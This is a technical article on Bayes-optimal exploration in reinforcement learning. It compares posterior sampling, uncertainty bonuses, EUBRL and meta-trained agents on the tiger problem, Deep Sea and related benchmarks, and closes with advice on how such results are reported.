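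The loss can also be arbitrarily large for posterior sampling. If the penalty for the tiger rises from 500 to 5,000, the value of posterior sampling falls to −2,405, while always listening is still worth −10. These objections come from an independent recalculation of the example and the proof, not from a published correction.

### Deep Sea and ensembles with random priors

Posterior sampling is much better suited to problems where the agent can learn about a reward only by seeking it out. Deep Sea tests this kind of exploration in isolation. The agent starts in the top left corner of an *N* × *N* grid and moves down one row per step, to the left or to the right. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/*N*, and moving right in the bottom right corner also gives a reward of 1. Only one sequence of *N* moves reaches that reward, for a total of 0.99, and every other sequence totals zero or less.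 The action that moves the agent right is chosen at random for each cell and then stays fixed.

An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 1/2^*N*, or less than once in a billion episodes when *N* is 30. An agent that chooses again at every step, with a 90% chance of moving right each time, completes 20 moves in a row only 12% of the time. If it instead makes that choice once at the start and keeps to it, it succeeds 90% of the time.

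Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, get this persistence from an ensemble of Q-networks. Their algorithm, BootDQN+prior, picks one network at random for each episode and follows it throughout. Each network has its own fixed random prior function and trains on a random half of the transitions. It also uses its own targets, so its values at successive steps are consistent with a single guess about the environment.

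The agent explores because of the prior functions. In Deep Sea, it sees no positive reward until it reaches the corner, so networks without priors may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in cells the agent has never visited. With random priors, at least one network is likely to predict a positive value for an unvisited cell, and when the agent follows that network, it heads for the cell even if it is many steps away.

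Osband and colleagues tested grids from *N* = 5 to *N* = 60, with 20 networks and five runs per size. Only the version with additive priors scaled to the large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as *N*³. Doubling *N* from 30 to 60 therefore multiplies the learning time by about 8, whereas acting at random would multiply it by about a billion. Another way to include a prior, penalising the distance between each network's weights and their initial values, gave little or no benefit.

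BootDQN+prior had the same advantage when the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart, with a reward only for balancing it near the centre and a penalty for moving. It learned the task, while none of the other agents reached a positive score. In van der Vaart's later tests, an ensemble of this kind failed on a similar task with the benchmark's default settings, so the method's success seems to depend on tuning.

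*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about priors with a single network instead of an ensemble. Its agent, DP-DQN, mixes imagined data from a prior with real transitions. When the researchers reduced the weight of the imagined data to zero, the agent had only zero-reward transitions to learn from and no incentive to visit new states.

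Deep Sea rewards persistence, but it has no action like listening, whose only benefit is information. An agent finds out whether the corner holds a reward by going there, which is also what it would do if it believed the reward was there. Posterior sampling gathers information only through actions that would be best in some possible environment, and going to the corner is one of them. Good results on Deep Sea therefore do not show that an agent would give up reward for information. On the search-and-rescue grid, which requires listening, BootDQN+prior did not learn to listen, although its lack of memory may also explain that failure.

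The quality of the draws also matters. Some methods produce random Q-values by dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Osband and colleagues prove that with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change the spread of these values, so an agent that relies on dropout is as unsure after a thousand identical observations as after one.

### What a regret bound allows

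The theory behind posterior sampling limits its regret against the best policy for the true environment. Osband and colleagues quote a bound for a close relative of BootDQN+prior that uses tables or linear functions instead of neural networks. Its expected regret after *T* steps grows no faster than roughly

$$\sqrt{|S|\,|A|\,T},$$

where |*S*| is the number of states and |*A*| the number of actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with 100 states and 2 actions could lose up to 0.14 per step over 10,000 steps, but only 0.014 over a million. The average loss per step tends to zero, so the agent eventually learns to act almost as well as if it knew the environment.

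Such a bound is a poor measure of how much reward an agent loses while learning. In the tiger problem, posterior sampling opens the wrong door first half the time, which earns 510 less than taking the gold. Opening either door reveals where the tiger is, so the agent loses nothing more, and its expected regret without discounting is 255 however long it continues. The Bayes-optimal agent gives up some reward for a few hints and rarely opens the wrong door, so its expected regret is about 45. Neither total grows with *T*, so a bound on the growth of regret doesn't distinguish the two agents.

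The failure of the mean-model and QMDP agents does show up in their regret when waiting carries no penalty. They lose 10 at every step indefinitely. After 26 steps they have lost more than posterior sampling loses in total, so a designer who cared only about the long run would be right to prefer it, despite its disastrous first step.

The bound also does not cover deep networks. Osband and colleagues describe it as a sanity check in simple settings rather than a guarantee of correctness in complex ones. Their *N*³ result on Deep Sea agrees with the tabular theory, but it is an empirical finding from one family of environments.

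### Paying for information or for uncertainty

A bonus can make the mean-model agent listen even when waiting carries no penalty. Suppose the agent gets an extra reward for each bit of information it expects to gain about the tiger's position, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A hint provides 0.39 bits at the start, 0.21 at a lead of one and 0.05 at a lead of two. Opening a door provides all the remaining information, which is 1 bit at the start, 0.61 at a lead of one and 0.20 at a lead of two. The agent still plans as if its belief were fixed, and it replans after every step. The last column excludes the bonus.

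| Bonus per bit | What the agent does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Waits forever | 0 |
| 10 | Listens until one side leads by two, then waits forever | −2.4 |
| 25 | Opens a door at a lead of three | 59.9 |
| 100 | Opens a door at a lead of two | 61.9 |
| 300 | Opens a door after one hint | 20.2 |
| 500 | Opens a door at once | −155 |

Any bonus between about 31 and 163 per bit produces the Bayes-optimal policy, but the method does not identify this range. A small bonus can be worse than none, because the agent gives up reward for hints it never uses. With a very large bonus, the agent opens a door just to gain information.

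A bonus for uncertainty about Q-values fails in a different way. To an agent that knows where the tiger is, listening is worth 89 and waiting 90 in both environments, so a QMDP agent has no uncertainty about either value. Opening a door is worth either 100 or −410, so its value has a standard deviation of 255 at the start. If a QMDP agent adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each action's average value, it waits forever when the multiple is below 0.96 and opens a door immediately when it is above. No multiple makes it listen, because listening gets no bonus even though it reduces uncertainty about the doors.

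Caron and colleagues point out that bonuses for prediction errors also reward aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 100 whenever a hint differs from its prediction. Even when it knows where the tiger is, it predicts 15% of hints wrongly, so listening gives −1 + 15 = 14 on average. Taking the gold gives only 10, so the agent listens forever. An information bonus avoids this problem because hints provide no information once the agent knows where the tiger is.

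### The uncertainty Bellman equation

A bonus for one step does not tell the agent how uncertain it is about everything that follows. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, pass uncertainty back from later steps in the same way that the Bellman equation passes back value. With discounting, their equation for a given policy is

$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{s',a'}\mathbb E[P(s'\mid s,a)]\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,u(s',a').$$

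Here ν is the uncertainty about the immediate reward and next state, π is the policy, and *u* estimates the variance of the Q-value. The discount factor γ is squared because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

Adding variances instead of standard deviations can make a large difference. Suppose an agent must choose between a single uncertain reward with variance 1 and a chain of ten independent rewards with variance 0.1 each. Both totals have a standard deviation of 1, but a bonus that adds up the ten standard deviations gives 3.16 for the chain. The agent would have to try the chain ten times as often as the single reward before their bonuses were equal. In an experiment where the single reward was better, an agent that used the uncertainty Bellman equation took far less time to discover this, averaged over 500 runs, than one that used the standard bonus.

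O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that *u* is an upper bound on the true posterior variance if the agent cannot return to a state within an episode. If it can return, *u* can be much too small. In the earlier example of a machine that can only run slowly, *u* gives a standard deviation of 5 instead of the correct 15, just as the epistemic Bellman operator does. O'Donoghue and colleagues suggest removing loops by making a separate copy of each state for every step. This restores the bound only if the agent also treats the copies' rewards as separate unknowns, even though those rewards are the same.

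The bound can also be far too high. When transitions are unknown, ν includes the square of the largest possible Q-value times the number of possible next states, divided by the number of visits. With ten steps, average rewards between −1 and 1 and five next states, this term is 500 divided by the number of visits. The agent would need 500 visits to bring the standard deviation from this term down to 1.

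For neural networks, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate ν from the last layer's features and train a second output to predict *u*. At each step, the agent draws a random value for each action from a normal distribution with variance proportional to *u* and takes the action with the highest value. They acknowledge that most of the theorem's assumptions fail here and call the method a heuristic.

It nevertheless worked well on Atari games. Over 57 games with three runs each, the median score was 126% of a human expert's when the agent passed uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time. Ordinary Q-learning with random exploration scored 79%, and adding a bonus to the reward gave 77%. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, the agent reached about 3,000 points after 500 million frames. Tracking value uncertainty can therefore improve exploration in large problems.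 How close the agent comes to Bayes-optimal play is unknown, because nobody can calculate Bayes-optimal play for Atari.

### Kolter and Ng's guarantee

Bonuses that depend on visit counts have stronger theory. Kolter and Ng analysed a mean-model agent that adds a bonus proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+n(s,a)+\alpha_0(s,a)},$$

where *n* is the number of visits to a state and action and α₀ is the total of the prior counts. With a suitable scale, they proved, the agent comes within a small margin of the Bayes-optimal value on all but a polynomial number of steps. This is one of the few guarantees for a fast method that uses the Bayes-optimal policy as its standard. It does not conflict with their theorem about fast-shrinking bonuses, because a Bayes-optimal agent can also stay on the wrong arm forever.

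The guarantee limits the number of bad steps but not how much reward each one loses, and a single bad step in the tiger problem can lose 510. Ma and Lee also note that the method assumes known rewards, so it does not apply to the tiger problem in its usual form, where the agent does not know which door gives which reward.

### EUBRL

EUBRL, which Ma and Lee published in December 2025, replaces part of the estimated reward with epistemic uncertainty. They argue that simply adding a bonus can mislead the agent, because the estimate is itself unreliable when the agent knows little. The agent plans with this reward:

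$$r_{\text{EUBRL}}=\Big(1-\frac{\mathcal E}{\mathcal E_{\max}}\Big)\,\hat r+\frac{\mathcal E}{\mathcal E_{\max}}\,\mathcal E$$

Here r̂ is the estimated reward, 𝓔 is the agent's epistemic uncertainty about the action, and 𝓔_max is its largest possible value. Suppose the estimate is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 1/√*n* after *n* tries. The agent plans with a reward of 0.35 after 4 tries and 0.19 after 100. Adding the uncertainty to the estimate would instead give 0.7 and 0.3.

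Ignoring an unreliable estimate is dangerous when it predicts a large loss. At the start of the tiger problem, opening a door has an expected reward of −245. If 𝓔 is based on the standard deviation of the expected reward, it is at its maximum for the doors, so the agent gives the −245 no weight. The agent considers only a large positive reward for uncertainty and opens a door immediately, for a value of −155. Ma and Lee assume in their theory that rewards lie between zero and a known maximum, and they treat every loss as a part of learning that shrinks relative to the total over time.

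Their experiments include two small problems from Strens. In Chain, the agent has to cross five states to reach a large reward, and its actions sometimes have the opposite effect. In Loop, it can go round one loop for a reward of 1 or another for a reward of 2, but one wrong move in the better loop sends it back to the start. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 steps.

| Method | Chain | Loop |
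|---|---|---|
| BEETLE | 1,754 | not reported |
| Mean-model | 3,078 | 233 |
| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| Kolter and Ng's bonus | 3,430 | 386 |
| Variance-based bonus | 3,465 | not reported |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

The best possible total in Loop is 400, and an agent that knew only the worse loop would get 200, so the mean-model agent's average of 233 suggests that it usually settled for the worse loop. On Chain, EUBRL's lead over the variance-based bonus is smaller than the standard errors. A crude approximation of the right equation can perform worse than a good solution of a simpler one. BEETLE approximates full planning over beliefs but scored well below the mean-model agent, which does not plan to learn.

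EUBRL's advantage was larger on harder problems. Ma and Lee tested it on a noisy version of Deep Sea, where moves toward the reward sometimes fail and a second cell gives random rewards that average zero. With a prior that encouraged exploration, EUBRL solved every grid size in all 20 runs. They also designed LazyChain, where the agent starts in the middle of a row of states and receives a reward of -1 for each move. The reward at the left end only just offsets the penalties for getting there, the reward at the right end is much larger, and staying still has no penalty. LazyChain resembles the tiger problem with no penalty for waiting, since an agent that doesn't value learning has good reason to stay where it is. EUBRL solved LazyChain more reliably than the other methods.

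Posterior sampling scaled poorly even on the ordinary Deep Sea grid, although BootDQN+prior had done well there in the 2018 experiments. Ma and Lee suggest that it draws new environments too often and keeps exploring after it has nearly finished learning. Their test was also strict, because an agent succeeded only if it matched the optimal policy exactly for several episodes in a row. An agent that still occasionally draws a wrong environment can fail while losing very little reward.

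The regret bound for EUBRL matches the best possible rate only after about |*S*|³|*A*|/(1 − γ) steps. For Chain, with 5 states, 2 actions and the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiments, this is 5,000 steps, five times as long as the experiment. With 100 states, 2 actions and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 200 million. The bound therefore does not explain EUBRL's performance over such short runs, and the experiments are separate evidence that it learns quickly.

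Ma and Lee also prove that EUBRL can fail. If the prior is confident and wrong, the agent's uncertainty may be too small to make it try the better arm of a bandit, and it can choose the worse one indefinitely. With one commonly used reward prior, the uncertainty estimate depends on how much the observed rewards vary, so in an environment without noise it can drop to zero before the agent has learned enough. All their experiments use tables of counts. Extending EUBRL to neural networks would require a reliable estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and they list this as an open problem.

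## Judging how close a trained agent is to Bayes-optimal

In the tiger problem, a QMDP agent comes within 2 of the optimal value even though it never listens to gain information. A high return is therefore weak evidence that an agent plans its actions in order to learn. The strongest test compares the agent with an exact solution, but researchers can compute one only for small problems. For larger problems, they can design tasks that an agent can solve only by seeking information. Both tests give stronger evidence than ordinary benchmark scores.

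### Returns and choices

Even with an exact solution, return is a noisy measure. In the tiger problem, the optimal agent's return is 2 higher than the QMDP agent's, but single runs vary so much that an evaluator needs about 5,200 runs of each policy before this gap is twice its standard error. The difference is visible in their actions as soon as one side leads by two, when the optimal agent opens a door and the QMDP agent keeps listening until the lead is three.

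Counting wrong choices is misleading too, since some matter far more than others. Listening at a lead of two loses 2.3 in expected return, opening a door after one hint loses 46, and opening one at the start loses 217. If the exact Q-values are known, the evaluator can weight each choice by its loss:

$$V^*(h_0)-V^\pi(h_0)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\max_a Q^*(h_t,a)-Q^*(h_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

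The left side is the gap in expected return between the optimal policy and the agent's policy π. Estimates of the right side are much less noisy because they don't depend on luck with the doors. The agent that waits for a lead of three loses 2.3 each time it listens at a lead of two. After discounting, this happens 0.87 times per run on average, which accounts for the gap of 2.

### Trained networks against exact Bayesian agents

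*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared recurrent networks with Bayesian solutions on 14 small tasks. The networks were trained on environments drawn from a known prior, as in RL², with 20 steps per episode. Unlike BEN in its tiger test, they had to learn without the exact posterior. In ten tasks, the networks predicted the next coin flip, category or measurement. In the other four, they played a two-armed bandit with yes-or-no or normally distributed payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95.

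For the prediction tasks, they measured how far the network's forecasts were from the exact Bayesian ones. For the bandits, they compared total rewards, because several policies can be equally good. Over ten training runs per task, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agents. Networks that saw only the last few observations did much worse.

The bandit benchmark, however, uses the Gittins index, which is not exactly optimal when episodes end after 20 pulls. A network could therefore earn slightly more than the benchmark, as RL² did in short trials. The comparison uses the absolute difference in reward, so it would not show which agent was ahead. For yes-or-no payoffs, an exact calculation would have needed to cover only 10,626 combinations of success and failure counts.

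Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the networks work like Bayesian agents internally. An exact agent predicting coin flips stores only the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into the exact agent's state, and a third to do the reverse. They then checked whether each translated state was close to the real one and produced the same output.

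Translating from the network to the exact agent worked well by both measures. Translating from the exact agent to the network sometimes changed the outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network stores more information than the task requires. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but can leave the network in different states, so the counts alone cannot determine the network's state. This difference does not reduce the return as long as both states lead to the same actions.

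In the bandit tasks, even an untrained network's memory could be mapped accurately to the exact agent's state, because a large random recurrent network keeps an almost complete record of its inputs. Being able to decode a belief from an agent's memory is therefore not evidence that the agent learned to form that belief or uses it.

The published NeurIPS reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) praise the analysis but question how far it extends. One reviewer objected that a two-armed bandit has a smooth, simple value function, and that learning it in 100 million training steps is no evidence about harder problems. The same reviewer noted that chess and Go programs search ahead because the best move is not a simple function of the position. Another reviewer asked why anyone would expect these networks not to be Bayes-optimal on such easy tasks, and wanted them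 tested outside the training distribution.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on harder tasks. They tested RL² against an agent that also learns to predict its next observation and reward, as VariBAD does. Both agents came close to the optimum on a version of the tiger problem with a penalty of 100. When the tiger could move and only 70% of hints were correct, only the predictive agent came close to the optimum. The predictive agent also performed nearly optimally when trained with 70% accurate hints and tested with 80% accurate ones, while RL² did clearly worse.

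### Problems that only information-seeking solves

Kuo and colleagues also designed a bandit in which, unlike in Deep Sea, the agent has to give up immediate reward to get information. One of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm, the oracle, gives at most 1, but the amount identifies the best arm. With six pulls and a discount factor of 0.95, using the oracle first and then the best arm has an expected discounted return of 22.0, compared with 12.4 for trying the ten arms one by one. The predictive agent learned the optimal policy. RL² learned to consult the oracle but did not use the answer consistently.

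*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) found memory-based agents that never learn to explore. In one of its tasks, an agent moves blindly around a grid for ten episodes. Each reward location has a fixed value between −4 and 2. The average value is −1, but a third of the locations are good, with an average reward of 1. Visiting one new location in the first episode raises the agent's expected total reward only if, when the location is good, the agent goes back to it in more than three of the remaining nine episodes. An untrained agent does not do this reliably, so exploring lowers its total reward and training teaches it to stay still. It then never gets the experience it would need to learn to go back to good locations.

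| Method | Bandit with a sure arm | Grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not reported | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not reported | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Posterior sampling | 123.3 | not reported | not reported |

HyperX extends VariBAD with a novelty bonus during training. In Norman and Clune's bandit, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while the others average zero but include some better arms. Four of the five RL² runs chose the sure arm on all 100 pulls. When Norman and Clune reduced that arm's reward to zero, RL² explored and did well. This is good evidence for their explanation of the failure, since only the reward for not exploring had changed. The bandits of Mikulik and colleagues have no such arm, which may be why similar agents did so well there.

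First-Explore avoids the trap by training two policies. One is trained to maximise the reward in the current episode, and the other is rewarded when its exploration helps the first do better in the next episode. After training, Norman and Clune choose the number of exploratory episodes that gives the highest total reward. The method is still an approximation, because the exploring policy does not plan for later exploration and ignores any losses it causes. Ignoring losses would be dangerous in the tiger problem.

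In the maze, each of three locations gives +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, and Norman and Clune calculate that no agent can average more than 0.64. This matches the best expected total over four episodes with perfect navigation. The first visit loses 0.4 on average, but if the location is good, the agent can return to it in the remaining three episodes for 3 more, and if it is bad, a second location is still worth trying. First-Explore scores 0.47, so it is at most 0.17 below the optimum. This gap is a more informative measure of how close it is to Bayes-optimal than its lead over RL².

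### Changing the price of information

An agent can pass a test at one price by habit. If each hint in the tiger problem has a different price, the optimal policy changes at two points:

| Price of a hint | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 31 | Listen until one side leads by two |
| 31 to 176 | Listen once, then open the favoured door |
| Above 176 | Open a door at once |

An agent that always waits for a lead of two looks optimal when the listening penalty is 1 or 30. When the penalty is 40, it loses 31 on average, while an agent that listens once loses 19.

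*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) ran such a test on agents built from the language model Qwen3-8B. The agent had to read a data file in an unknown format. At each step it could check one feature of the format or try running its code, and each action carried a penalty that reduced the final reward. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained agent always checked a feature before first running its code, whatever the relative penalties. When the researchers also gave it estimated probabilities for each format, it adjusted to the penalties and its average reward was 0.268.

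Ding and colleagues also used a small puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize of 1. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its final reward by γ, or commit to one. When they told the model the probabilities and let it reason, it matched the optimal policy in 94% of problems, compared with 23% when it did not know them. Without the probabilities the model had no prior to plan with, so the lower figure is not evidence of bad planning.

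Their "optimal" rule is to commit to the most likely box if its probability is above γ, and otherwise to check that box. This is correct for two boxes but not always for three. Suppose the probabilities are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and γ is 0.6. An agent following the rule checks the first box, which is worth 0.6 × (0.58 + 0.42 × 0.6) = 0.50, but committing to that box is worth 0.58. A Bayes-optimal agent would therefore sometimes break the rule, so the match rate does not measure how close an agent is to Bayes-optimal.

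In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) gave GPT-4o a tiger problem with a penalty of 100 and a discount factor of 0.95, in which the first hint is free and opening a door ends the episode. When the model saw only the latest hint, it opened a door immediately in all 40 episodes. When it saw the exact posterior instead, it listened 1.45 more times on average and earned 3.1 (95% confidence interval −4.4 to 8.2).

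They did not run an optimal policy for comparison, but the exact solution is easy to calculate. The agent should wait for a lead of three, which takes 3.2 more hints on average and gives an expected return of 5.0. The agent's return alone cannot rule out optimal play, because its confidence interval includes 5.0, but the number of hints shows that the agent stopped too early.

Other language-model agents stop too late. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents on an information source that kept failing. When the researchers raised the limit on actions from 8 to 16, agents that knew the limit made about twice as many calls to the source and succeeded no more often. They stopped because they reached the limit rather than because of the evidence that the source was failing.

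*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives an example in which training improved a model's decision about when to stop inspecting options. Before training, the model paid 134 to inspect all 14 options and ended with −40.71. After training, it stopped after eight inspections, paid 27, chose the same option and ended with 66.29. This is a single pair of runs, and the extra inspections may have been a reasonable bet given what the model knew at the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their mistakes are poor evidence of how those models would behave.

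### Benchmark scores and bounds

Most benchmarks have no exact solution, so a higher score shows only that one agent beat another. On an easy benchmark, scores may be too close to show even that. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), the regret of people, language models and standard algorithms on a two-armed bandit differed by about as much as one bad choice adds. With four arms, people did much better than the language models and the algorithms.

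The return of an agent that knows the true environment is an upper bound, but it can be far too high. In the tiger problem it is 100, so an agent that earns 59.9 appears to fall short by 40 when the real shortfall is 2. Information gain is also an imperfect measure. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand and Pepe, 2025) found that many language models ask uninformative questions in a cooperative game of Battleship, and compared its improved agents with the highest achievable information gain. But an agent can lose more reward by gathering information than the information is worth, for example by opening a door at the start of the tiger problem.

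### Why a small Bellman error can hide wrong values

A researcher without an exact solution might check how closely the Q-network satisfies its own Bellman equation. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that this is a poor measure of accuracy. Let Δ be the error in a Q-value and Δ′ the error in the value of the next state and action. For a fixed policy, the Bellman error is

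$$\epsilon=\Delta-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\Delta'].$$

If every value is 100 too high and γ is 0.99, the targets are 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 1. If the errors are instead +1 or −1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is also 1, although the values are a hundred times more accurate. With γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 is consistent with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

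An error shared by all the values leaves the agent's choices unchanged, but a much smaller error that differs between actions can change a close decision. In the tiger problem, the Bellman error would have to stay below about 0.115 at every history and action to guarantee the right choice at a lead of two.

Missing data make the problem worse. Suppose the data contain only one transition, from state A to state B, and all rewards are zero. With γ = 0.9, values of 90 for A and 100 for B give a Bellman error of zero on these data, although both true values are zero. History-dependent Q-networks are particularly vulnerable to this because their data omit most possible continuations.

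Fujimoto and colleagues confirmed this on five simulated robots by comparing a method that minimises the Bellman error directly with one that uses a target network. On the noisiest data for a humanoid robot, the first method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, and its values were off by 63% of the average true value. The second had a Bellman error of 484, but its values were off by only 10%. When they compared networks trained by the same method, using data from the policy they were evaluating, a lower Bellman error did go with more accurate values. Bellman error can therefore help to monitor one method under those conditions, but it can't be used to rank different methods.

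### What a report should state

Hoppmann and Scholz observe that papers on meta-learning rarely define their performance measures mathematically, which makes fair comparison difficult. A report that claims near-Bayes-optimal behaviour should state at least the following:

- The prior from which the test environments come, and whether the agent trained on the same one.
- The exact optimal value for the same horizon and discount factor. If nobody can calculate it, the report should give an upper bound and the score of a simple policy that does not plan to learn.
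- The average return over the prior, with its standard error and enough runs to include rare disasters. A median or a result from one chosen environment cannot replace it.
- The result of every training run. RL²'s average of 56.1 on Norman and Clune's bandit comes from four runs that earned exactly 50 and one that earned about 80.
- The computation used, both in training and for each decision, including any simulated experience.
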